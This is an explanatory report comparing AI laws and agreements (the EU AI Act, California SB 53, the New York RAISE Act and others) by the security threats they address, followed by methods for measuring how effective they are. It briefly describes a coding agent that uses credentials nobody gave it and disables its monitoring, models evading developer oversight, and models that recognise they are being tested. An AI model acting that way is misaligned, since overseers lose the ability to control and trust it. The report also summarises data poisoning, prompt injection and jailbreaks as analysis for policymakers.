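# How national AI laws and international agreements compare against AI security threats

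## The threats, the laws and the agreements being compared

Governments deal with security threats from advanced AI through statutes, executive orders, technical standards, voluntary testing and international agreements. Most of these concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. A few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train them at great cost. The instruments differ in whom they bind and when they take effect. Their drafters also had different threats in mind, and a rule that works against one threat can be useless against another, so a comparison has to begin with the threats.

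AI security threats can be divided into attacks on AI systems, the use of AI systems to attack others, and AI systems acting outside their developers' instructions without anybody wanting them to. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations, instead sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as the effects of AI on work. It places loss of control under malfunctions and has no separate heading for attacks on AI systems. The vocabulary for those attacks comes from computer security.

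### Attacks on AI systems

The standard reference on attacks against AI systems is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement and standards agency. It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it perform wrongly, extract private information or, with generative models, get around the owner's restrictions. The March 2025 edition is still current.

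In a data poisoning attack, the attacker controls part of the data a model learns from during training. The classic case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users in real time. Users poisoned it within 24 hours of its release in 2016, and Microsoft took it down. Developers of large models are also exposed because they scrape text from all over the internet. An attacker can buy some of the web domains on a published list of training sources and replace their content. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a word or phrase that triggers behavior the attacker chose, while the model otherwise seems normal.

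Adversarial inputs target a trained model. The attacker alters an input, often so slightly that a person would not notice, to make the model misread it. For example, researchers have made image classifiers read stop signs as speed limit signs. Prompt injection is the equivalent for language models. A language model receives the application developer's instructions and the text it has to process in a single stream, so a command hidden in the text can override the instructions. Vassilev and colleagues liken this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases that exploits a similar flaw. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the command in a web page or document that an AI agent later reads while working for someone else.

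Two further attacks extract confidential information by querying a trained model. Model inversion reconstructs what the training data looked like, typically producing a representative of a class rather than an exact record. In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries and infers the model's architecture or parameters from the answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that exact extraction is impossible and that even building a functionally equivalent model is computationally prohibitive in general.

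Theft of weights is much simpler. The weights are the learned numbers that make a model work, so a thief who copies them has the whole model. The thief may be a network intruder or an employee, and doesn't need to know anything about machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host AI to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, so their NIST taxonomy doesn't cover this kind of theft. A legislator who copied it unchanged would cover theft by query but not direct theft of the weights, which is worse.

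*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, whose top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict of interest they disclose, though those companies could not sell a deterrence strategy.

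Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions. Nobody has such proofs for the machine-learning algorithms in common use, and most defenses for them are in place because they seem to work. A law can therefore reasonably require security practices and testing, but not a model that no one can fool.

### Misuse and loss of control

In misuse, a person uses a model to help them do harm. Lawmakers worry most about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For example, a novice trying to produce a pathogen might ask a model for the step-by-step troubleshooting help that an experienced virologist could give. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help of this kind. They also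 cite AI companies' own security analyses, which indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their cyber operations.

AI capabilities have advanced quickly. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Misuse is hard to legislate against partly because defenders want the same ability.

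Misuse of AI systems and attacks on them overlap in jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its developer designed it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues count a jailbreak as an attack on the system because it defeats the system's restrictions, but the eventual victim is usually a third party.

Loss of control can happen without an attacker. For example, a coding agent told to finish a task might use credentials nobody gave it and switch off the monitoring that would have caught it. Gekker and colleagues treat such cases as a security problem in their own right, in which the agent threatens the infrastructure that hosts it. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release could miss a dangerous capability.

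US state legislators have written misuse and loss of control into a single term, catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same words for it. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of the following:

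- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The cyberattack clause applies only where the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It would seem to cover a hacker who points a model at a target and leaves it to run unsupervised, but it may not cover one who consults the model at every step, however large the damage. CSIS lists cyberattacks among the risks that all the US bills cover but does not mention this condition, which makes the two state laws look stricter on hacking than they are.

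The definition does not cover attacks on AI systems. Theft of weights instead falls under "critical safety incident", another term for events that developers must report. How that term applies to the July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is a separate question.

The threats need different rules because they differ in who suffers and who is at fault. An attack on an AI system first harms its owner and users, so the owner has a commercial reason to guard against it, but not to protect strangers whom a thief might later harm with a stolen model. Misuse harms outsiders and requires a malicious person, whom safeguards can obstruct and criminal law can punish. With loss of control, there may be no one to punish or deter, so any duty has to fall on the developer. That duty has to start before customers use the model, because it can escape control while still inside the company that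 built it.

### Terms that recur in the laws

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators use it as a rough sign of capability, and the state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations. FLOP refers to the operations themselves and FLOPS to operations per second, but CSIS confuses the two in its definition. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach 10^26. Ten thousand such chips would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The threshold applies to the total number of operations, regardless of how long training takes. New York and Illinois also include the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning.

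The terms for AI developers and deployers differ between jurisdictions, which can mislead readers comparing their laws. The EU calls the developer of a system its "provider" and the organization that uses it the "deployer", as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. A hospital that runs a diagnostic tool is therefore a deployer. In New York and Illinois, to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party, other than for purposes such as evaluation. Under that definition, the developer is usually the one that deploys the model, and the hospital is a customer. EU law also includes importers and distributors between the provider and the deployer, while the state laws put their duties on developers.

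Hard law is legally binding, and a public authority can enforce it. Soft law is guidance, a code or a promise with no legal force of its own. NIST's taxonomy is soft law and states that it creates no legal requirement. The boundary is not always clear, however. Large developers write their own safety frameworks, which set out how they identify, test for and reduce severe risks. New York and Illinois will make a large developer liable to a civil penalty for breaking its own framework, which turns the company's promise into an enforceable duty while still letting the company choose much of its content.

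### The instruments and their dates

The table gives the position in December 2026. For the US states, "adopted" means the date on which the governor signed.

| Instrument | Adopted | Takes effect | Legal force | Responsible authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 13, 2024; amended July 8, 2026 | In force August 1, 2024, with duties in stages; amendments July 27, 2026 | Binding | AI Office of the European Commission for general-purpose models; national authorities for most other systems |
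| EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI | July 10, 2025 | The duties it helps companies meet apply from August 2, 2025 | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the Act | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Binding | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Binding once in effect | Office within the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
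| Illinois SB 315 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 | Binding once in effect | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | December 26, 2024 | January 22, 2026 | Binding | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| China's Interim Measures for generative AI services | July 10, 2023 | August 15, 2023 | Binding | Cyberspace Administration of China, with six other bodies |
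| US Executive Orders 14179 and 14365 | January 23 and December 11, 2025 | On signature | Bind federal agencies, not developers | White House and the agencies |
| US order on access to models before release | June 2026 | June 2026 | Voluntary for companies | Federal government |
| UK testing of frontier models | November 2023 | Since then | Voluntary; no statute behind it | AI Security Institute |
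| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | May 17, 2024 | About three months after five signatories ratify, at least three of them Council members | Binding on states that ratify | Conference of the Parties |
| G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct | October 30, 2023 | Same date | Voluntary | None; the OECD collects companies' reports |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 21, 2024 | Same date | Voluntary promises by companies | None |

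New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, though secondary pages disagree about the date. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version on December 19, 2025, the date of the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). That version was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, which would have been in March 2026. The legislature then passed an amending bill, which the governor signed on March 27, 2026, according to the legislative tracker BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The bill changed the effective date to January 1, 2027, which also appears in the New York State Senate's consolidated copy of the statute. It also replaced the entire original article, so summaries from the winter of 2025–26 can be wrong about more than the date. For example, some give a threshold of 100 deaths for the gravest harms, while the new text has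 more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Of the three state laws, only California's binds anyone in December 2026. Illinois's law has attracted the most attention for its independent audits, which no other US jurisdiction requires, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) observes. Its first audit duty is still more than a year away.

The EU's AI Act changed in the same summer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed to 2027 and 2028 many duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a category defined by use in sensitive fields. It also expanded the AI Office's enforcement powers, so earlier descriptions of EU enforcement need checking against the amended Act.

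The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. The two 2025 orders mostly aim to remove regulation, and the later one uses federal funding to pressure states over their AI laws. The June 2026 order lets companies voluntarily give the government access to models before release. Even without an AI statute, the government has binding powers. According to CSIS, it used an export control directive on June 12, 2026, to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

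## Choosing criteria for effectiveness

A law reduces a threat only if it covers the organization whose conduct matters and imposes a duty relevant to the threat. The organization then has to obey, or someone has to find out that it hasn't and be able to act. The changed conduct also has to make harm less likely or less severe.

Theft of model weights shows how each step can fail. A law with a compute threshold doesn't cover a developer whose models fall just below the threshold. A law that covers the developer but only requires it to publish test results doesn't make the weights any safer. A company might promise tight access controls in its safety framework and then let most of its engineers copy the weights because this speeds up their work. A regulator who only reads the framework wouldn't notice. And a company that keeps every promise could still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence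 service that can defeat the required controls.

It can be hard to tell even whether a rule applies to a particular AI system. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) cites a study of more than 100 AI systems by the appliedAI Institute for Europe. The institute classed 18 percent of them as high-risk under EU rules and 42 percent as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40 percent. Coverage is clearer under a compute threshold, at least when the developer discloses how much compute it used.

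Detection differs from the other steps because a company may obey a law that nobody enforces, either because it agrees with the law or because it fears bad publicity. Detection matters for companies that would otherwise disobey. In a hypothetical case, skipping a safeguard saves a company $5 million and the penalty is $20 million. If the regulator finds one breach in ten, the expected penalty is $2 million, and a company that cares only about money will skip the safeguard. If the regulator finds half, the expected penalty rises to $10 million and the company will obey.

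### Output, outcome and impact

Political scientists faced the same problem when they tried to find out whether environmental treaties work. They call a treaty, together with the rules and bodies around it, a "regime", and they separate its effects into output, outcome and impact. Output is the rules and institutions themselves, outcome is the change in behavior of those the rules target, and impact is the change in the underlying problem. *Multiple Measurement of International Regime Effectiveness* uses all three to compare the ozone and climate regimes. For ozone, the output includes the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The outcome is that manufacturers stopped making most of the chemicals that destroy ozone, and the impact is the resulting recovery of the ozone layer.

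The output of an AI law is its coverage, the duties it imposes and the regulator's legal power to inspect, all of which anyone can read in the statute. The outcome is whether those duties are obeyed and what the regulator actually does to find breaches. The impact would be less theft, misuse or loss of control.

The gap between output and outcome can be large. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites a review of 45 US federal AI requirements in which fewer than 40 percent could be verified as implemented from public records. The true share could be higher, because agencies may have implemented some of the others without a public record. But an analyst who compared countries by counting requirements would have credited the United States with all 45.

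### The counterfactual problem

To credit a law with an effect, one has to estimate what would have happened without it. Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, built this into their measure. They compare actual policy with both a no-regime counterfactual, meaning what states would have done anyway, and a collective optimum, meaning the best result for all the states together:

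effectiveness = (actual − no-regime) ÷ (optimum − no-regime)

Helm and Sprinz score a treaty from 0, if it changed nothing, to 1, if it achieved everything it could have. They applied this measure to two treaties on cross-border air pollution in Europe and found positive effects.

Suppose there are ten frontier AI developers, and eight would publish a safety framework without a law. A law then requires all ten to publish, and nine do. Compliance is 90 percent, but the law has changed the conduct of only one of the two companies that would not otherwise have published, so its effectiveness score is (9 − 8) ÷ (10 − 8) = 0.5. If nine companies would have published anyway, compliance would still be 90 percent, but the law would have had no effect.

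CSIS found that the state AI bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror what the industry already does, so high compliance with them is weak evidence that they work. These laws could still stop companies from dropping their safety practices later, when competition gets harder, but that effect might take years to show.

Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos to the general public is a good test case because, according to CSIS, no authority could have compelled it. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models, but legislators removed that clause. If the clause had been kept and in force, Anthropic would probably have made the same decision, and many people would have credited the law.

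Researchers usually estimate what would have happened without a rule by comparing those it affects with similar people or firms it doesn't. That is difficult here because there are only a few frontier developers, and they sell the same models almost everywhere. A company that improves its security because of California's law also improves it for customers in Texas. The EU's duties for general-purpose models and California's law took effect within five months of each other, so it is hard to say which caused a change in conduct. If reported incidents rise after a reporting duty takes effect, AI may have become more dangerous, or companies may be reporting incidents they used to keep quiet.

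Impact is even harder to measure, because the disasters that the state laws aim to prevent are rare. Suppose an excellent law halves the chance of a catastrophe, from 2 percent a year to 1 percent. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then about 90 percent without the law and 95 percent with it, so five such years are almost no evidence that the law works. It would take about 68 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favor the lower risk by two to one. These figures are also invented, but any realistic ones would lead to the same difficulty.

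The optimal level of risk is also unclear. Economists can estimate the point beyond which further cuts in air pollution cost more than they are worth, but nobody has a comparable estimate for frontier AI. The optimum can't be zero risk, since that might mean having no frontier models.

Researchers studying environmental treaties overcame some of these problems because they had many treaties and decades of data. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compared the findings of two large quantitative projects and concluded that regimes do make a difference. Ronald Mitchell, another scholar in the field, argued that researchers could move on from asking whether an agreement had any influence to asking which agreements had more, and why. AI law does not yet have comparable evidence. A comparison made in December 2026 can cover output well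 and outcomes in part, but it has very little direct evidence of impact to draw on.

### What the published comparisons measure

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) sets out a taxonomy of AI regulation with eleven metrics, including whether a law has been adopted, which sectors it covers, how authorities enforce it, what sanctions they can impose, and whether it acts before or after harm occurs. The paper applies them to the EU's AI Act, China's Interim Measures, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, and bills in Canada and Brazil. The adoption metric proved important because President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, the Canadian bill stalled, and Brazil's was still before its legislature when the paper came out.

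The taxonomy includes only elements that appear in all the documents and that coders can measure without much discretion. This makes the coding more consistent but excludes any duty that only one jurisdiction imposes, which is often what someone comparing security laws wants to find. None of the eleven metrics records which threat a duty addresses. Under enforcement, the taxonomy records whether a text provides for things like regular reporting, outside audits or a new agency, but not whether the agency has money and staff. The paper reports that budgets were hard to establish because they aren't in the legislation.

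Al-Maamari compares the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and China on five criteria: risk mitigation, comprehensiveness, adaptability, transparency and accountability, and stakeholder engagement. The study comes closest to claiming to measure impact, because its risk mitigation criterion is whether a framework "effectively" deals with harms. The evidence is mostly legal texts, other scholars' work and four case studies, none of which involves a frontier model. The cases are a German hospital's diagnostic tool, self-driving cars in California, a British lender and facial recognition in a Chinese city.

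The hospital case shows how easily an evaluation can overlook what would have happened without the law. Al-Maamari says the AI Act's oversight strengthened trust in the tool and added staffing costs. But the Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply in 2025, and the EU has since postponed many of them. The hospital may have been preparing for them, or following older rules on medical devices and data protection. Al-Maamari also reports much faster diagnosis, which is an effect of the AI tool rather than the law.

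The CSIS comparison is the most useful of these for frontier models because it examines in detail who has duties, which models are covered, which risks developers must consider and how severe an incident must be to count. It covers nine frameworks: six US state bills, the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. Only three of the state bills have become law. All nine call for a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation, and all except Anthropic's call for security measures.

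CSIS concludes that EU law covers more models, risks and harms than any current state law. This finding concerns output, meaning what the laws cover, and does not show that Europeans are safer. CSIS also cites outside graders who rated most companies' safety practices poorly, and it warns that legal mandates alone cannot close the gap between what regulators intend and actual protection.

### Scoring laws by their wording

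Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, go further and turn legal texts into numbers. They state plainly that their scores show how much a text emphasizes a policy goal, not how effective or desirable it is. They score five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each goal has a rubric, which is a list of topics with a weight for each. The rubric for safety and security is:

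| Topic | Weight |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | 25% |
| Incident reporting and transparency | 15% |
| Cybersecurity | 15% |
| Human oversight and accountability | 15% |
| Whistleblower protections | 10% |
| Third-party audits and compliance | 10% |
| Physical and individual safety | 10% |

State-sponsored cyberattacks and espionage fall under the separate national security rubric, so the score for a law on AI security threats is split between two rubrics. Only the antitrust rubric includes enforcement capacity, with a weight of 20 percent. Carvão and colleagues explain that antitrust law mostly acts after the fact and depends on enforcement. One of the 24 experts they interviewed suggested adding enforcement to every rubric, which would have brought the scores closer to measuring what laws achieve.

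The weights come partly from how often topics appear in 91 model policies and partly from judgment. Incident reporting was not prominent in the texts, but the experts Carvão and colleagues consulted strongly supported it, so it got a weight of 15 percent. The experts found the numerical weights too abstract to criticize, and the team mostly asked them about the topics instead.

The scoring method splits each law into overlapping 200-word pieces. An embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, then compares each piece with a definition of each topic. The law's score for a topic is the score of its best-matching piece. Its total score is the sum of its topic scores, each multiplied by the topic's weight. A single well-matched passage can therefore decide a topic's score, regardless of whether it requires something, restricts it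 or makes an exception to it.

The results show that emphasis on safety and security is a poor measure of protection. An international standard for AI management scores 61.75 on safety and security, and NIST's risk management framework scores 59.70. Both are voluntary, yet they outscore the EU AI Act (58.08), California's SB 53 (55.28) and New York's RAISE Act (53.28). Executive Order 14365, which sets out to challenge state AI laws, scores 49.26, and the Sherman Act, an antitrust statute from 1890, scores 36.51. SB 53 also appears a second time in the dataset, as an example of industrial policy, with a safety score of 43.87. The two entries probably use different parts of the law, but the gap between their scores is larger than the gap between the EU AI Act and the executive order.

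Carvão and colleagues also gave their rubrics to six commercial language models, with one prompt meant to imitate how a policy analyst would use them. The prompt set a scale on which 50 means moderate, explicit coverage, 75 means strong and detailed provisions, and 100 means that the topic is a central focus with enforceable mandates. For SB 53 on safety and security, the models gave these scores:

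| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.75 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 50 |

The law looks middling by DeepSeek's score and strong by Gemini's. Newer models have replaced all six and may agree more. Still, with a spread of nearly 29 points, nobody should compare laws using scores from different models.

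The commercial models also concentrated their scores on a law's main subject. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, Gemini and Grok gave 100 for antitrust and almost nothing for industrial policy, while the embedding method gave 50.31 and 39.24. Carvão and colleagues conclude that commercial models miss a law's secondary themes. The Sherman Act's score suggests instead that the embedding method gives a middling score to almost any legal text, and Carvão and colleagues accept that the embedding model may cause some of this bunching. A score near zero seems right for a law that doesn't address AI safety.

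The next table sets the four comparisons against the steps that a law has to complete.

| Comparison | Coverage | Relevant duty | Obedience | Detection | Lower harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparing Apples to Oranges* | Broad sectors | Type of rule, not the threat | Left out | Powers in the text | Left out |
| Al-Maamari | Broad sectors | General types of risk | A few cases | Powers in the text, a few cases | Judged without a counterfactual |
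| CSIS | In detail | In detail | Outside grades of companies | Duties to report, audits, whistleblowing | Left out, with a warning |
| Carvão and colleagues | Left out | Emphasis on topics | Left out | Emphasis on reporting and audits | Left out |

### How weights decide the ranking

The method used to combine the scores for separate steps into a total can determine which framework ranks higher. In a hypothetical example, framework A scores 0.9 on coverage and 0.3 on enforcement, while framework B scores 0.4 and 0.8. Averaging the scores gives both frameworks 0.6, but multiplying them gives A 0.27 and B 0.32.

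| Method | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, with weights of 0.6 for coverage and 0.4 for enforcement | 0.66 | 0.56 | A |
| Add, with the weights swapped | 0.54 | 0.64 | B |
| Multiply | 0.27 | 0.32 | B |

Every row compares the same frameworks. They tie at 0.60 when the weights are equal, so changing the weight on coverage from 49 to 51 percent changes which framework scores higher, and few people could defend choosing one of those weights over the other.

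Adding scores assumes that strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another. This is reasonable when the benefits are separate. For example, a law might make model weights harder to steal and also make it harder to get a model's help with a bioweapon, and each benefit is worth having without the other. Adding is wrong when steps depend on each other. A law that covers every developer but is ignored by all of them would score 0.6 with the first set of scoring weights, although it achieves nothing. Multiplying would give it zero. The rubric by Carvão and colleagues adds scores, so a law that doesn't require testing could in principle still score 75 out of 100.

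Multiplying suits a chain of steps because it needs no weights and the result has a plain meaning, provided each score is a share of what got through the step before. Suppose covered developers account for 90 percent of the risk and obey in cases that account for 30 percent of that. The law then changes the conduct behind 27 percent of the risk. If the required conduct prevents half of the harm it is aimed at, the law removes 13.5 percent of the total. Some analysts raise each score to the power of its weight before multiplying, but this brings the old problem back. With weights of 0.6 for coverage and 0.4 for enforcement, A would lead again, by 0.58 to 0.53.

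The figure for obedience has to include companies that obey because they expect to get caught, so multiplying it by a separate figure for detection would count weak detection twice. There are also often several ways to detect a breach, and their detection rates shouldn't simply be multiplied together. If audits catch 50 percent of breaches and whistleblowers independently catch 40 percent, together they miss 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent and catch 70 percent.

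Multiplying rubric points gives a meaningless number, because a 50 on the scale used for the language models means moderate coverage of a topic, not half of anything. Multiplying also compounds errors. Five steps at 0.8 each give 0.33, but if each true value could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, the product could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.59, which is a wide enough range to hide most differences between real laws.

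### One score or a profile

A single score lets legislators, who face hundreds of AI bills and can't study each one, sort the bills quickly and follow changes over time. It also requires analysts to state their weights, whereas a reader given a list of strengths and weaknesses will weigh them privately and perhaps differently each time. Carvão and colleagues publish their weights and code so that people who disagree with the weights can substitute their own.

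The alternative is a profile, which reports each step separately without a total. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar et al., 2026) partly takes this approach. It scores the policies of eight jurisdictions, but ties each judgment to the provision behind it and shows how the categories differ. It assesses both what the texts promise and whether institutions are ready to carry out their commitments, though only on paper. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) is more detailed, with a separate record for each provision.

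For AI security threats, the case for a profile is stronger. A total hides which step failed, which legislators need to know to fix the law. More inspectors won't help, for example, if the dangerous developer is below the threshold. A total also mixes threats that need different rules, so good protection against misuse can hide a lack of protection against theft. And once legislators care about a score, they have a reason to write laws that raise it. One expert whom Carvão and colleagues interviewed worried that rubrics with many lines could encourage too much intervention, since every added provision can raise the score.

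A profile can still sometimes support a ranking. If one law does better than another at every step, it ranks higher whatever the weights, and whether one adds or multiplies the scores. A and B can't be ranked this way, because A reaches more developers and B is better enforced. Choosing between them depends on whether the most dangerous developers are among those that only A covers.

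## Recording what each law requires

A profile of a law depends on an accurate record of its duties. Provision-level coding records each duty separately, noting who must do what, when, with what legal force, and what happens if they don't. Labels for whole laws, such as "strict" or "covers incident reporting", are too coarse because one statute can impose strict duties on some companies and weak ones on others, and can mention a subject without regulating it.

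Josephine Schwab and four colleagues used this method in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper from August 2026. They coded the rules of nineteen national jurisdictions and the EU, and found 101 relevant legal and policy documents. None of the twenty jurisdictions has a company that trains frontier models.

### Choosing jurisdictions, a date and texts

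Schwab and colleagues left out the United States and China because they wanted to study jurisdictions that have to govern models built elsewhere. They set the cutoff at California's threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. By outside estimates, Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada fell below it. They also wanted a spread of regions and languages that the team could read. Because they picked the sample deliberately, they warn against generalizing from it.

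The next step is to fix a cut-off date, since laws can change during the research. The team coded the laws from June 8 to July 30, 2026, and accepted documents published up to the last day. The EU's amending law had entered into force three days earlier, so the dataset includes a reporting rule it added. The dataset excludes a South Korean notification on high-performance AI that was still a draft, although the final version may fill part of a gap the team found in Korea's reporting rules. Anyone using the dataset in December 2026 has to check for four months of later changes.

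The researchers used inventories from the OECD and UNESCO to find documents, then read the originals in official gazettes and statute databases. They did not accept summaries, commentary or news reports as sources.

To be in scope, each document then had to either define general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or contain a rule that responds to the particular risks of such models. A general AI law with a rule on AI that escapes human control would pass this test, even if it never mentioned general-purpose models. Every document except a national strategy also had to direct somebody to do something. Bills could qualify, but expired laws and most voluntary promises by companies could not. No South African document qualified, because the only candidate was a draft policy that the country never adopted.

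The team extracted provisions in four areas:

- assessment of systemic risks;
- evaluation of models and verification of claims about them;
- prohibitions, with the monitoring needed to detect breaches;
- reporting of serious incidents.

None of these areas covers protecting model weights from theft, so a country with an excellent law on this could still have no entries in the dataset. A comparison of security threats needs a fifth area for weight theft, and somebody would have to search all the texts again to fill it in.

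### Coding one clause

For each provision, the researchers copied the exact wording and then filled in a form where most fields had a fixed list of answers. They recorded the document's legal status separately from the strength of its language. This matters because most of the 94 requirements they coded as "must" are in documents that aren't legally binding. They also recorded whether a "should" came from a regulator with enforcement powers.

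The same approach works for US state law, which Schwab's team did not code. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the RAISE Act as amended in March 2026. Section 1422(3)(a) would look like this on a coding sheet:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Statute, adopted but not in force until January 1, 2027 |
| Bearer | Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue |
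| Object | Any critical safety incident involving its frontier models |
| Action | Report to an office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Timing | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has |
| Wording | Mandatory ("shall") |
| Consequence | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation, but only for large frontier developers |

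The civil penalty for failing to report is in section 1427, not in the clause itself, and it applies only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty under that section if they don't. A coder who read only the clause would leave the consequence blank, and one who recorded the penalty without noting whom it covers would make the law look stricter than it is.

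The object of a reporting duty also depends on a definition elsewhere in the law. A critical safety incident usually involves actual harm, but the term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Schwab and colleagues count a reporting duty only if actual harm can trigger it. They would count this one because actual harm is among its other triggers, but they would not count a duty to report only near misses.

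They also make one record per section by default, which is too coarse for this statute. Section 1422 contains a separate duty to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also requires large developers to send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These duties have different deadlines and triggers, so each needs its own record.

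### Recording absences and asking experts

An empty cell in a comparison table can mean that a country has no rule or that nobody looked. To distinguish the two, Schwab and colleagues recorded a confirmed absence only when a completed search found nothing. A search was complete once a researcher had checked every type of source and an outside expert had reviewed the results without pointing to another document. If the researchers couldn't finish a search, they marked the coverage as uncertain. A confirmed absence is still weaker evidence than a provision that anyone can read, because one overlooked regulation would disprove it.

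The dataset has 587 records, made up of 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. The absences can't each be a finding about one jurisdiction and one area, as the paper describes them, because twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations, or 92 with the three subnational units that the paper lists separately. Many of the 205 must refer to something narrower, probably single documents. A guidance note with no reporting rule would then add an absence even if another law in the same country required reporting. Quoting the figure as 205 gaps in national law would therefore be a mistake.

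The team interviewed experts on Canada, Chile and Japan and got written reviews for the other seventeen jurisdictions. Experts can catch errors and explain how people treat a text in practice. For example, Japan has no binding law in the dataset, but the Japanese interviewee said that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The coding sheet still has to list the document as soft law, because that is its legal form, so the expert's point belongs in a separate note.

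### What the twenty-jurisdiction study found

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law, and more than half of those are from the EU and Brazil. Of the 101 documents, 42 define the class of models they cover. Five of the 20 binding documents do, so a company can face an enforceable rule without a clear definition of which models the rule covers.

Sixteen jurisdictions are active in at least three of the four areas according to the abstract, but fifteen according to the conclusion. The coverage table supports sixteen when counting EU law for Germany, where it applies directly, and fifteen when counting only domestic law. Both figures include Chile, whose only document is a bill that has not passed.

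A more serious inconsistency affects the finding most relevant to frontier models. According to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. But the chapter on evaluation counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as a binding provision that applies to the model's developer. Until someone settles how to read Article 30, it is safer to conclude that such duties are very rare outside the EU.

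Brazil's rules on AI in its courts are classified as hard law in the paper's findings but as soft law in its reference list. The dataset has ten provisions on judicial oversight, all Brazilian and probably all from these rules. Reclassifying them as soft law would cut the share of binding provisions from 22 percent to just under 20 percent.

Schwab and colleagues also tested whether their scope rule had shaped their results. Twelve documents had qualified only because they defined something like generative AI by what it produces. Including them might have exaggerated one of the main findings, that most rules target the use of AI rather than the models. The team removed these documents, which held 12 percent of the provisions, and concluded that the pattern was stronger without them.

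The word "sharper" seems wrong for this finding. The team reports that removing the documents shifted the remaining sample toward rules on models, so the scope rule probably exaggerated the pattern a little. The effect on the binding share must be small, however, because the share would rise only to about 25 percent even if none of the removed provisions were binding.

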